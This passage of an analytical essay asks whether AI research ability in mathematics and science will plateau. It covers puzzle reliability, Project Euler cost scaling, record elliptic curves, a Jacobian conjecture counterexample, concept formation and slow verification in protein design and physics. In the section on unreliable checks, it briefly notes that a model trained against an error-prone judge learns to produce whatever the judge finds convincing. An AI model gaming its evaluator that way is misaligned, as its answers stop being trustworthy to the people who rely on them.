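At 99% reliability, requiring a three-vote lead results in a wrong move about once in 970,000 moves, and requiring a four-vote lead about once in 96 million. The total cost for s moves grows in proportion to s ln s, only slightly faster than s. But if each call has to produce several moves, the cost grows exponentially with the number of moves per call, because long answers rarely match exactly.

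Voting reduces accuracy when the model is usually wrong. If it gets a move right 40% of the time, requiring a three-vote lead lowers that rate to 23%. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) found moves like this in Checker Jumping. The models made almost no errors on most moves, but they got a few "hard steps" wrong more than half the time. Extra votes could not fix these errors, and one wrong move ruined the whole solution.

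The LEAD method therefore has the model predict eight moves ahead when its answers disagree, starting from both the current position and the one before, and takes the vote over those longer predictions. A bad move can lead to a contradiction a few moves later, so looking further ahead can reveal the mistake. With 12 checkers of each colour, OpenAI's o4-mini succeeded in 16% of runs with ordinary voting and 56% with LEAD. With 13, the figures were 0% and 76%. GPT-5.2 with LEAD solved the puzzle with 17 of each colour, which takes 323 moves, in 80% of runs. The hard steps also mostly differed from model to model, so a second model could often help where the first was stuck.

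In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), Utsho, Ameen and colleagues tested six unaided models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine kinds of puzzle and again saw accuracy drop sharply beyond a certain puzzle size. They argue that the sudden drop is a sign of pattern matching, because a system that really followed an algorithm would get worse gradually. But their own analysis of the Tower of Hanoi includes the pⁿ formula, which predicts a sudden drop even for a system that follows the algorithm with a small, constant error rate.

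The puzzle results are therefore weak evidence for a plateau. Most of these experiments banned outside tools, but a model that can run code avoids nearly all the errors, and a person writing out a million moves by hand would surely make mistakes too. The hard steps are more worrying for research. If a model makes the same mistake at a step in a proof every time, more attempts will not help, and it will need a checker, a different approach or another model.

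### Project Euler

People might be better than AI at finding a strategy, which is different from following a known one. In September 2025 Gowers suggested that the work needed to find a proof grows faster with difficulty for AI than for people. Machines carry out simple operations much faster, but people may be better at ruling out hopeless approaches early. If so, AI would do far better than people on easy problems but fall behind on hard ones, and this limit would be specific to AI.

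Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, tested this with problems from Project Euler, a website whose problems combine mathematics with programming and have a single number as the answer. They analysed 3,840 attempts at 50 problems by 26 AI configurations, meaning a model with particular settings, sometimes running as an agent. For each configuration they fitted the relationship

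t_machine = a × t_humanᵇ

Here t_human is the typical time the five fastest people take to solve a problem, and t_machine is the number of tokens the machine wrote in all its attempts at the problem, divided by the number of successes. The constant a reflects the machine's overall token use, and b is how steeply that use rises with difficulty. A problem that takes people ten times as long takes the machine ten times as many tokens if b is 1, and a hundred times as many if b is 2. Gowers's suggestion implies that b is greater than 1.

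b was below 1 for 20 of the 25 configurations with usable data. It was 0.64 for GPT-5.4, 0.72 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.47 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For GPT-5.4, this means a problem that took people ten times as long needed only about 4.4 times as many tokens. All five configurations with b above 1 were agents, which may do more explicit searching, but most of those estimates are very uncertain.

Holmes and Schmitt offer several possible reasons for the low values. People spend much of their time writing and debugging code, which models do quickly. Models also know more standard techniques, so they may not have to search as widely. And they may waste tokens double-checking easy problems, which would make cost seem to rise less with difficulty than it does.

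The fit includes only problems that a configuration solved in at least half its attempts, so b describes the cost of problems it can already solve fairly reliably. For the three strongest models, b stayed below 1 when the threshold was changed to a quarter or three-quarters of attempts. But the fit cannot include problems that a model never solves, because their cost per success would be infinite.

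For most configurations, the probability of success fell roughly exponentially with the time people needed to solve a problem, as it would if a model had a constant chance per hour of making a mistake it could not recover from. GPT-5.4's success rate halved for about every 4.1 additional hours of human time. If that continued, it would solve a 40-hour problem about once in 900 attempts and a 100-hour problem about once in 25 million. Even if each attempt used few tokens, the cost per success would eventually become unaffordable. This is a long extrapolation, because only three or four of the problems took the fastest people longer than about four hours.

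So b can be below 1 even when a model cannot solve the hardest problems. Holmes and Schmitt conclude that these models lacked reliability rather than efficiency. They suggest that mistakes and dead ends accumulate during long reasoning, and that agents cannot yet build an understanding of a problem over weeks as a researcher does. They also suspect that models are worse at inventing new tools than at using existing ones.

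This ceiling is not fixed. The same fit gives a halving time of only about seven minutes for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came out less than a year before GPT-5.4. Each time the halving time doubles, the number of attempts needed falls to its square root, so 25 million would become 5,000. Checking partial results would reduce the number further, since the model would not have to start again after every mistake.

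The human side of the comparison is also imperfect, because the five fastest solvers are the best of a large field and some of them may have used AI. When Holmes and Schmitt published the study in June, they also assumed that AI had not contributed to research mathematics on a comparable scale. That assumption is now out of date, because AI solved famous problems over the next five months.

### Two searches in mathematics

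Two searches from 2026 show how differently cost can behave in real research. The first was for elliptic curves of high rank. An elliptic curve has an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b, and a rational point on it is a solution where x and y are both fractions. Drawing lines through known rational points can produce more of them. The rank is the number of independent starting points needed to reach all the infinite families of solutions. Most curves have rank 0 or 1, and nobody knows whether the rank can be arbitrarily large.

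Noam Elkies of Harvard found a curve of rank at least 28 in 2006, and he and Zev Klagsbrun found one of rank at least 29 in 2024. In August 2026 Levent Alpöge and the cryptographer Ava Howell used an unreleased Claude model to find curves of rank at least 30 and then 31 within days. Bischoff reports in *Anthropic's AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve* that their prompt was fairly simple, although both know the field well. In October Elkies, Klagsbrun and the amateur number theorist Samuel Li found one of rank at least 32. A post by theHigherGeometer (2026) gives the curve's equation, which has a coefficient of more than 100 digits.

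Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports Li's estimate that he and others have searched about 10¹⁹ curves, largely with AI. They have found thousands of curves with rank at least 30 or 31, but only three with rank at least 32. Curves seem to get rarer so quickly as rank increases that this kind of search could soon become impractical.

All the record curves came from a technique that Elkies devised in 2006, which finds promising curves by slicing through a suitable surface. Li has found several more useful surfaces since August, so the search has improved in method as well as speed. But finding more curves cannot settle whether ranks are bounded, because a new record leaves open the possibility of a higher limit, and failing to find a new record proves nothing. Blair Butler of the University of Sydney, who helped find one of the rank-32 curves, told Quanta Magazine that settling the question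 would seem to need a new idea. His collaborator Lewis Combes sees no sign that any person or AI has one, so people and AI currently face the same obstacle.

The second search was for a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns maps that use polynomial formulas to turn a list of complex numbers into another list of the same length. If a quantity called the Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant, the map never sends two different points that are close enough together to the same point. The conjecture was that polynomial formulas can then always reverse the map, so that it never sends two different points to the same point, however far apart they are.

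On 20 July Alpöge announced a counterexample in three dimensions. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, note that he credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable with work that led to the map. Writing u for 1 + xy, the map sends (x, y, z) to the three numbers

- u³z + y²u(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
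- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere. But the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. Anyone who knows some calculus can check this by hand, and Ramos and colleagues verified it in the proof checker Isabelle the same day.

Tao thinks it highly unlikely that brute force would find such a map. He explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new, that the determinant of a map like this could have had C(21, 3) − 1 = 1,329 non-constant terms, all of which have to vanish. A polynomial of degree seven in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust, so the map's three polynomials have 360 in total. Even a search limited to whole-number coefficients from −12 to 12, a range that includes this example, would have about 10⁵⁰³ maps to try, and all the world's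 computers together could check only a negligible fraction of them.

Mathematicians later worked out why the cancellations occur. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, and any one of them can be the linear polynomial, with the other two forming the quadratic. So three different pairs give the same cubic, just as the map sends three points to one. If a suitable condition fixes the scale and keeps the two polynomials from sharing a root, no nearby pair gives the same cubic. Remarkably, one three-dimensional slice of this construction is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space, and Tao says he cannot fully explain this geometrically.

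Tao's post explains why the map works but not how Claude found it. If his judgement about brute force is right, the model must have ruled out almost all the possibilities without trying them, whether or not it followed the route mathematicians later reconstructed. Gowers had expected people to be better at ruling out possibilities in this way.

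## New concepts, choice of questions and understanding

Every famous problem that AI solved in 2026 was a question people had already asked, in terms they had already defined. The theory version of the plateau hypothesis predicts that AI will solve only questions of this kind, because it can recombine known ideas but not form new concepts. No result so far refutes this version, which makes it the strongest one left in mathematics.

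### Deduction, induction and abduction

Defenders of the theory version often start from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who distinguished three kinds of inference. He illustrated them with a bag of beans:

- **Deduction** applies a rule to a case. All the beans in this bag are white and these beans came from it, so these beans are white.
- **Induction** derives a rule from cases. These beans came from this bag and they are white, so all the beans in the bag are probably white.
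- **Abduction** looks for an explanation. All the beans in this bag are white and the beans on the table are white, so perhaps they came from the bag.

Only deduction guarantees its conclusion. Abduction can also produce a new rule when no existing rule explains a surprising result, and some new scientific theories begin this way.

Zahavy, of Google DeepMind, argues that language models have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but cannot make the abductive "jump" to new axioms. The word "jump" comes from a diagram Einstein drew in a letter to a friend. In the diagram, an intuitive jump leads from experience to axioms, and logical steps lead from the axioms to testable predictions.

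### Could a model have invented general relativity?

Zahavy uses general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a test case. He asks whether a language model with the knowledge available to Einstein could have come up with the theory.

He argues that induction would have failed because Newton's theory left almost no prediction errors for a system to learn from. Experiments had shown that an object's resistance to acceleration matches the pull of gravity on it to about one part in a billion. The only known anomaly was a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet. For a system that learned by reducing its errors, an extra planet would have been a simpler explanation than a new geometry of space and time.

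Deduction needs premises, and Zahavy thinks a modern model could plausibly derive general relativity if someone supplied Einstein's assumptions. It might even avoid the mistake that delayed Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann by two years. In 1913 they had nearly the right equations but dropped them because they wrongly concluded that the equations did not reduce to Newton's law when gravity is weak.

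The assumption that mattered most was the equivalence principle. In 1907 Einstein realised that a person falling from a roof would not feel gravity. Someone in a closed box accelerating through empty space would see every dropped object fall at the same rate, just as on Earth. Einstein concluded that acceleration and gravity are locally the same. Zahavy argues that Einstein got there by imagining physical sensations, and that a model trained on text cannot do this. Zahavy proposes giving AI "world models", simulated environments in which it can act and see what happens.

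One weak point in this argument is the claim that Einstein had no error to work from. Zahavy himself notes that Einstein was troubled by a conflict between Newton's gravity, which acted instantly at a distance, and electromagnetism, which worked through fields. Zahavy accepts that a model could detect such a conflict, but doubts that it could choose the right axioms to resolve it. So the lack of measurement errors would stop a system that only fits data, but not necessarily one that looks for contradictions between theories.

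The other weak point in Zahavy's argument is the role of the body. Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, offer Max Planck as a counterexample. In 1900 he proposed that matter exchanges energy with radiation only in units of size E = hν, where ν is the radiation's frequency and h is a constant. No bodily experience suggested this. They also summarise two other replies. Zheng-Xin points out that Richard Feynman later reached Einstein's equations by a largely deductive route from quantum theory. Farmer argues that some abduction consists of recognising that two separately developed structures are the same, which needs no physical interaction.

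Balani and Panda think Planck had to act because classical physics predicted infinite energy, and that a model cannot make such a jump because its errors have no consequences for it. But Planck had first found a formula that fitted new measurements, and he introduced the energy units two months later to explain it. His case shows that abduction does not require a body, but it is poor evidence that data plays no part in it.

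Experiments have so far tested only weaker forms of abduction. *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) used 259 problems to test whether fourteen models would abandon a default answer that the stated constraints ruled out. Several models did so and found a correct alternative, but the researchers had supplied both the constraints and the range of possible answers, which Einstein had to work out for himself. *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) notes that laboratory experiments have confirmed selected predictions from hypotheses generated by Co-Scientist, an AI system for scientific research. Models can therefore propose explanations that turn out to be right, but none of these hypotheses replaced the axioms of a field.

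### Four sources of new mathematics

Zahavy limits his proposal about world models to the physical sciences, although he thinks mathematics needs some kind of jump too. Gangloff argues that mathematics has no single jump. He describes four ways new concepts have arisen, and for each he distinguishes what current systems can probably do from what they cannot.

| Source of the concept | Example | Probably within reach | Probably out of reach |
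|---|---|---|---|
| Formalising an existing practice | The Turing machine, based on a clerk calculating by fixed rules | Judging a proposed definition by what follows from it | Noticing that the practice is worth defining |
| Borrowing from science | Entropy, which Kolmogorov and Sinai took from physics to classify abstract systems that change over time | Little, without a good world model | Seeing which physical quantity to borrow |
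| Solving a hard problem | Galois's groups | Finding an example or counterexample | Inventing a theory that reorganises the subject |
| Connecting distant fields | A link between algebraic and geometric properties of knots | Noticing that two known quantities are correlated | Building the theory that explains why |

The knot example dates from 2021, when a trained network found the correlation and a human mathematician worked out the theorem behind it.

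Gangloff gives one explanation for most of the last column. Systems such as AlphaEvolve search a space whose type is already fixed, because the problem specifies what kind of object to find, such as a set or a sequence with certain properties. Alan Turing had no such space to search. He first had to see that the practice of calculating was something he could define mathematically. On this view, more computation would not help, because the systems would only search the same space more thoroughly.

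He admits that his premise, that current systems only recombine known moves, is a conjecture. He inferred it mainly from the results up to August 2026, in which almost every notable discovery AI had made on its own was an example or a counterexample. He would drop the claim if a system proposed a new category of object that later proved fruitful.

The pattern has weakened because AI has since proved general theorems such as VP ≠ VNP. A general theorem does not have to involve a new kind of object, so Gangloff could still be right. But his description fits AlphaEvolve better than it fits a language model writing a proof. A proof can define any object its author can describe, so a model could in principle find new concepts, though they may be hard to find.

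### Galois and a new kind of object

By 1824 Niels Henrik Abel had shown that no formula using only arithmetic and radicals (square roots, cube roots and so on) solves every fifth-degree equation. Some of these equations can be solved this way, but nobody at the time could explain in general what distinguished them from the rest. For example, one solution of x⁵ − 2 = 0 is the fifth root of 2, while x⁵ − x − 1 = 0 has no solution in radicals.

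Galois studied the ways of rearranging an equation's roots. Take (x² − 2)(x² − 3) = 0, whose roots are √2, −√2, √3 and −√3. There are 24 ways to rearrange four roots, but only four of them preserve every relation between these roots that can be written with rational numbers. Exchanging √2 and −√2 preserves them all, but exchanging √2 and √3 does not, because the square of one is 2 and the square of the other is 3. Carrying out any two of the four rearrangements in turn gives one of the four, so they form a group.

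A solution in radicals builds up the roots in stages, each of which takes a root of some prime degree p. If the solution first introduces the roots of 1 that it needs, each later stage either leaves the group unchanged or shrinks it by a factor of p, to a special kind of smaller group called a normal subgroup. Galois showed that an equation is solvable in radicals exactly when such steps can shrink its group to a single element:

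- For x⁵ − 2 = 0, the group has 20 elements and shrinks from 20 to 10, then to 5, then to 1.
- For x⁵ − x − 1 = 0, the group contains all 120 rearrangements. It shrinks to 60 and then sticks, because that group of 60 has no normal subgroups except itself and the single element that changes nothing.

No list of solved equations would have contained this answer, because it concerns groups, which earlier mathematicians had not associated with equations. Mathematicians and physicists have since used groups to study many kinds of symmetry.

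Even this example involves some recombination, because Galois built on Joseph-Louis Lagrange's work on rearrangements of roots from about sixty years earlier. Gangloff concedes that every new definition consists of existing pieces, so he suggests a practical test. A genuine concept is usually short, and other people reuse it to prove things they could not prove before, whereas a counterexample is usually long and specific to one problem.

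This test can take decades to apply. Galois died in 1832, his work appeared in print only in 1846, and groups became a standard tool even later. If a model had invented a comparable concept in 2026, mathematicians might well not have noticed yet. The lack of a recognised AI concept so far is therefore only weak evidence that models cannot form new concepts.

### The quasi-Riemann proof

The best test of the theory version so far came from one of the hundreds of results that OpenAI released on 6 October, a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. This weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis states that, for some fixed number below 1, the zeta function has no zeros with real part above that number. OpenAI's model proved it with the number 7/8, for the zeta function and for all Dirichlet L-functions. Earlier mathematicians had ruled out zeros only in a region whose width shrinks toward zero higher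 up the complex plane.

The new theorem limits the error in estimates of the number of primes up to n to about n^(7/8), compared with about n^(1/2) under the full Riemann hypothesis (RH). But Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University told Quanta Magazine that "the vast majority of consequences of RH already follow from quasi-RH" (*AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?*, 2026).

According to Quanta Magazine, mathematicians had long expected that any such proof would have to introduce new concepts. They had good reason to, since more than a century of work with the known tools had not produced a strip of any width. André Weil and later Pierre Deligne had also proved the analogue of the hypothesis over finite number systems with the help of large new geometric theories, and many number theorists hoped for something similar here.

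The proof needed no new concepts. Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology, whose techniques the proof partly relies on, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

The main object in the argument is the Möbius function. It equals 0 for numbers divisible by the square of a prime. For every other number, it equals +1 if the number of prime factors is even and −1 if it is odd. If the zeta function had a zero with real part β, the running total of the Möbius function up to X would sometimes reach about X^β in size. Showing that the +1s and −1s cancel well enough would therefore rule out zeros with large real parts.

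Ji (2026), in *Proof of Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using Q(i)*, gives a shorter version of the proof, which works with numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers. It goes roughly as follows:

1. For each of many numbers u, form a Möbius sum in which a fourth root of 1 that depends on u multiplies each term. When u is a fourth power, these multipliers are all essentially 1, so the sum is the one that controls the zeta function's zeros.
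2. Add the sums for all values of u. A standard technique called Poisson summation rewrites the total in terms of Gauss sums, which are sums of roots of 1 with a great deal of hidden symmetry. The symmetry shows that the total is small.
3. Use a known theorem to show that few of the sums can be large when u is not a fourth power, so these sums contribute little altogether.
4. Conclude that what remains, the part from the fourth powers, must be small as well. This rules out zeros of the zeta function to the right of a fixed line.

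Ji's line is at 599/600, a much weaker result than OpenAI's 7/8. OpenAI's proof uses sixth roots of 1 and a symmetry of cubic Gauss sums known since the 1970s.

Other mathematicians soon used the result. *Averages of Artin characters and their relation to the Davenport–Heilbronn theorem* (2026) uses it to improve error estimates, and reports that Cureton and Thorner extended the method to the zeta functions of all number fields with the help of another AI system, AxiomProver. *A conditional bound Λ≤0.13963 for the de Bruijn–Newman constant* (2026) assumes the 7/8 theorem and derives a bound on a constant related to the zeta function. A later proof of the full Riemann hypothesis has superseded this last application. But the quasi-Riemann proof is still useful as evidence about how AI does mathematics, because experts have understood it, whereas nobody has read all of the later proof.

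One reading of this case is that recombining existing ideas can solve more problems than experts believed. They had studied this problem more closely than almost any other and still misjudged what solving it would take. If they can be wrong here, nobody can safely predict that AI will fail on another open problem because the solution needs a new concept.

Weil used new geometry to prove the analogue of the Riemann hypothesis for curves over finite fields. Stepanov later found a much more elementary proof for many of the same cases. So a new concept can be very valuable to the people who solve a problem without being necessary for solving it.

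The other reading is that AI has still not been shown to form new concepts. A system that could only recombine existing ideas might have produced this proof, so the proof gives no evidence that AI can do more. Both readings can be true. In that case the theory version still holds, but it is less of an obstacle to solving problems, because a system that never formed a new concept could still settle many questions that people had thought were beyond it.

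### Looking for new concepts in AI's proofs

*What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) surveys OpenAI's October release for new ideas, covering 38 groups of manuscripts on prominent problems. It grades the main devices in each proof as new, a new combination, incremental or unclear. A device counts as new if it is an object, inequality or form of argument with no known precedent, even if its parts are classical. Xie graded the quasi-Riemann proof as a combination "leaning new" and many other devices as new. However, Xie found no new foundational theory on the scale of motives or perfectoid spaces, two widely used frameworks created by human mathematicians.

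One lemma has begun to pass Gangloff's test of being short and reusable. It describes what remains of a logical formula after some of its inputs are fixed at random. OpenAI's model used it to prove that a certain problem requires very large circuits if they have only three layers. Xie reports using the same lemma to prove a lower bound for every fixed number of layers from three up. The lemma is still a much smaller advance than group theory.

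The grades are provisional because AI systems read the manuscripts and compared them with earlier work. Those comparisons turned up several closely related works that the manuscripts had not cited, so specialists would probably downgrade some of the "new" devices. The sample was also unlikely to contain many new theories that address no particular problem, because it consisted of answers that OpenAI's model had produced to stated problems.

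Experts who praise AI's originality have mostly not credited it with a new concept. The closest case found is a remark by James Maynard of Oxford about a result on the zeta function's zeros, which Claude produced in August while trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Maynard told Scientific American that the problem had needed "a new real idea, which this new result seems to provide", though a new idea for solving a problem is not the same as a new kind of object. The idea probably did not come from the person who wrote the prompt, because Anthropic says that Jarred Sumner, a staff member who is not a mathematician, asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis and left the mathematical choices to the model.

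In other cases a person clearly supplied the concept, as Elkies did for the record elliptic curves. The November proof of the Riemann hypothesis could contain new concepts, but people won't know until they understand it. Testing concept formation under controlled conditions is more direct, for instance by checking whether a model can form the concept of zero.

### From a proof to a theory

Some mathematicians locate the lasting human role in what happens after someone has found a proof. Tao divides the work of solving a problem into five stages:

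1. **Generation:** someone finds a proof.
2. **Verification:** people or a proof checker confirm that it is correct.
3. **Exposition:** someone explains it so that other mathematicians can follow it.
4. **Publication:** referees and readers study the result, accept it and start to use it.
5. **Canonicalisation:** the field restates the result in its natural generality, finds the right proof to replace the first one, and teaches it in textbooks.

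AI has greatly sped up the first two stages. Tao expects proofs, which used to be scarce, to pile up faster than mathematicians can absorb them. He finds that AI's exposition has nearly flawless grammar but often gives too much space to trivial steps and too little to new ones. He expects this to improve, but worries that very smooth text hides the places where readers should slow down.

Tao regards the last stage as the slowest, the most valuable and the hardest for AI to speed up, partly because a standard theory requires broad agreement among mathematicians. The stage also involves finding the right definitions, which is a form of concept formation. Tao adds that AI's success depends on the theories that people have built and rebuilt over centuries, because these are its training material. This suggests that a limit on forming concepts could also limit problem solving. If models can only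 use theories that people have already tidied up, they might run short of material once they have exhausted the current ones. There is no evidence yet that this is happening.

*The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) goes further and argues that theorems were never the main product of mathematics. Bessis quotes the mathematician Bill Thurston: "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." His evidence is his own career. He says one of his two best theorems was easy to prove, and the hard part was sensing that something like it ought to be true and finding the definitions that made it easy to state. He never submitted the paper containing that theorem to a journal. He later used one of its definitions as the key ingredient in solving a classical problem, and the solution made his reputation.

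If Bessis's experience is typical, counting solved problems is a poor way to measure concept formation, because the credit goes to the final theorem rather than the definition that made it possible. An AI system could therefore be better or worse at forming concepts than its count suggests.

His essay claims that good definitions are harder to find than proofs, which is a point about ability that may or may not hold for AI. It also claims that understanding matters more than theorems. This is a judgment about value and, like De Toffoli and Duede's criticism of the Riemann proof, it doesn't predict what AI will be unable to do.

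### Who chooses the questions

Choosing a question can also require creativity. Gangloff's example is the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. In 1986 Gerhard Frey proposed studying the elliptic curve y² = x(x − aⁿ)(x + bⁿ) that a solution would produce. He suspected that this curve would lack a property called modularity, which all elliptic curves with rational coefficients were conjectured to have. Kenneth Ribet proved him right. Frey's idea gave mathematicians a new reason to pursue the conjecture, and Andrew Wiles, partly with Richard Taylor, proved enough of it to show that Frey's curve, and therefore a solution, could not exist.

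Gangloff doubts that a model could make a move like Frey's, because there was no set of candidates to search. However, Frey's curve was a familiar type of object, and the new step was connecting it to Fermat's equation, so the example looks more like recombination than Gangloff allows. Claude's proposal to chain theta lifts in the work on the Riemann hypothesis may have been a comparable step, although only Alpöge's account describes it. It is still unclear whether models can choose good questions consistently. This matters beyond mathematics, because AI laboratories need the same kind of research judgement.

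Other writers treat the choice of questions as a human responsibility, whatever AI can do. Kasirzadeh (2026), in *A New Dawn For Mathematical Progress*, contrasts a "checklist" view, in which progress means solving a list of famous problems, with a view of mathematics as open-ended and tied to human purposes. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, writes that "a machine cannot decide what matters to us" and argues that mathematicians have to decide which results are worth having, though AI can help them explore and evaluate the options.

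Braverman calls his claim categorical, and it is true almost by definition. He says that mathematicians are not in a race to stay ahead of AI, even at proposing good questions. A model might learn to predict which problems mathematicians will find interesting, perhaps better than they can. Researchers could measure that ability, but it would not give the model authority over what people should care about.

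One way to separate the two kinds of claim is to ask whether a more capable system would make a difference. Better models could write clearer explanations, find better definitions and propose better questions, so a lasting failure at these tasks would be a genuine plateau. But acceptance by mathematicians has to come from mathematicians, and people decide what matters to them, so people could keep those roles even if AI surpassed them at every mathematical task.

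Braverman defends moving the goalposts when proofs become easy to produce. He writes that if someone discovered at noon how to make gold, nobody would object to appraisers lowering its price by dinner. This is a sensible way to decide what to reward, but it would ruin a forecast. Someone who redefines "the deepest advances" after each AI success to cover only what people still do better can never be wrong about a plateau, and so predicts nothing about what AI will be able to do.

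## Research where answers are slow or hard to check

A system that could form new concepts would still need a way to tell which ones were good. In mathematics, a verifier such as Lean supplies the rewards a model learns from during training, and afterwards lets the system discard bad attempts and keep the rare good one. Most research has no fast and reliable verifier, so the checking version of the plateau hypothesis holds that AI's success in mathematics may not carry over to other fields.

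Recent progress fits this version. Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in AI abilities and found it in three measures, which mostly cover programming and mathematics. In both fields, a program can check answers. But companies had also deliberately worked on both fields, so the data cannot separate the effect of easy checking from that of extra effort.

### What a slow or unreliable check costs

Each step of reinforcement learning requires rewards for the model's latest attempts. Zhu and Han's training run on competition problems took 1,200 steps. If the laboratory results for each step took a month, a run of that length would take a century, even with all of a step's attempts tested at once.

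The price of each check matters too. If each of those steps covered 100 problems, with eight attempts at each, the run would need 960,000 checks. Comparing that many numbers with the right answers would cost almost nothing, but laboratory tests at $100 each would cost $96 million.

Slow checks also hold back a system that has finished training. AlphaEvolve found its hypercube program overnight because it could score each attempt automatically and build on the best ones. A system that gets one result a month has to judge in advance which experiments are worth doing.

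In many fields the only quick check is an expert's opinion. Experts make mistakes, and those mistakes do more damage as problems get harder. Suppose that a model's attempts are right with probability p, and that a judge accepts every right answer but also a fraction f of the wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are right is then

p / (p + (1 − p)f)

The table shows this share for a judge who accepts 5% of wrong answers.

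| Attempts that are right | Accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 95% |
| 10% | 69% |
| 1% | 17% |
| 0.1% | 2% |

On the hardest problems, training with this judge would mostly reward wrong answers, and the model would learn to produce whatever the judge finds convincing. Requiring three such judges to agree would raise the last figure from 2% to 89% if their mistakes were independent. But experts with the same training, or copies of the same AI model, are likely to make the same mistakes.

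Real experts can be much less consistent than this. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a test by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, which in 2014 and 2021 had two separate committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the first accepted. Those figures imply that each committee accepted about a quarter of the papers. A second committee choosing a quarter of the papers at random would have rejected three-quarters of those the first accepted, so the committees agreed more than they would have by chance, but not by much.

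Human researchers also have to wait for experiments and put up with poor referees, so slow checks are a limit specific to AI only if people can manage with fewer of them. That may be the case, since a scientist might finish only a few dozen projects in a career and still learn to judge well which ones are promising, whereas reinforcement learning typically uses many thousands of attempts.

AI systems do have some advantages here. They can learn from the published results of past experiments, and developers can pool the experience of thousands of copies. Judgement that a model acquires on checkable problems might also help with problems that are slow or hard to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports MIT Technology Review's view that the central question is how far this kind of transfer goes.

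### Protein design

Checking a protein design takes longer than running a proof checker but less time than most tests in medicine. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and many drugs work by binding to a target protein in the body. A laboratory can make a newly designed protein and measure whether it binds to its target.

In November 2026 OpenAI tried this with its GPT-6 models, which are general-purpose rather than specialised for biology. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* gives evidence of binding across five targets. *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes the procedure. GPT-6.2 started from the three-dimensional structure of each target and designed small proteins to fit it. For one target, IL-7Rα, the model first proposed how the two proteins might interact, then wrote and ran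 code to explore shapes and amino acids that would support this interaction.

Specialised models supplied the amino-acid sequences for GPT-6.2's designs and selected the candidates to test. Onava, a protein company, then made and tested the proteins, including redesigned versions of parts of existing antibodies.

| Task | Designs tested | Designs that bound | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| New small proteins for five targets | 322 | 35 | 10.9% |
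| New binding loops for six nanobodies (small antibody fragments) | 182 | 128 | 70% |
| Modified fragments of five therapeutic antibodies | 272 | 179 | 66% |

The antibody tasks were probably easier because they started from proteins that already bound. Success with the new proteins also varied widely by target. According to oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), a report on a Japanese site, 18 of the 35 bound to a single target, IL-17A, and only one bound to TrkA.

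As 凤凰网 points out, the 10.9% success rate for new proteins is below the 19% in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model. The two teams used different sets of targets, so the comparison is rough. Either rate is useful to a laboratory that can test hundreds of designs. At 10.9%, about one in nine designs binds, and the laboratory does not need to know in advance which one.

Computer scores are a poor substitute for these tests. On the MotifBench benchmark, 43.7% of the designs from OpenAI's latest internal model met the computed criteria, against 27.8% for RFdiffusion, but nobody had yet made those proteins in a laboratory. In its write-up of an earlier protein project with Retro Biosciences, OpenAI warned that such computer tests are "often of limited value" because a better score may not make a protein more useful.

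Binding is also only the first thing a drug has to do. It must not interfere with other proteins, and it must stay stable, have the intended effect on the body and be safe. Checking all of this can take years of trials in people. Training on laboratory results could therefore make AI very good at designing proteins that bind, while its ability to design medicines improves much more slowly.

### A candidate theory of quantum gravity

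In November 2026 researchers used GPT-6 Astra to develop a candidate theory of quantum gravity. Such a theory has to combine quantum mechanics with general relativity. Pagel counted quantum gravity among the famous problems solved that year, but this is premature, because the theory might be consistent and still be wrong about the world.

Some of the checks are mathematical, such as whether the theory contradicts itself, whether its predictions are finite, and whether it agrees with general relativity where gravity is weak. A model could get quick feedback from checks like these. But people have worked for decades on other candidates, such as string theory, without finding out whether any of them describes nature.

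To test the new theory, physicists need a prediction that differs from those of general relativity and rival theories. The most direct test would be to collide particles near the Planck energy, where the quantum effects of gravity should become strong. That energy is about 10¹⁵ times what the Large Hadron Collider can reach.

Astronomers can sometimes look for tiny effects that build up over long distances. In some theories, light of higher energy travels slightly more slowly. If the fractional slowdown equaled the light's energy divided by the Planck energy, a gamma ray of 10 billion electronvolts that had travelled for three billion years would arrive about 0.08 seconds late. Fermi space telescope observations of distant explosions have already ruled out the simplest effect of this size. Astronomers can use existing data in this way to test the new theory only if it predicts such a delay.

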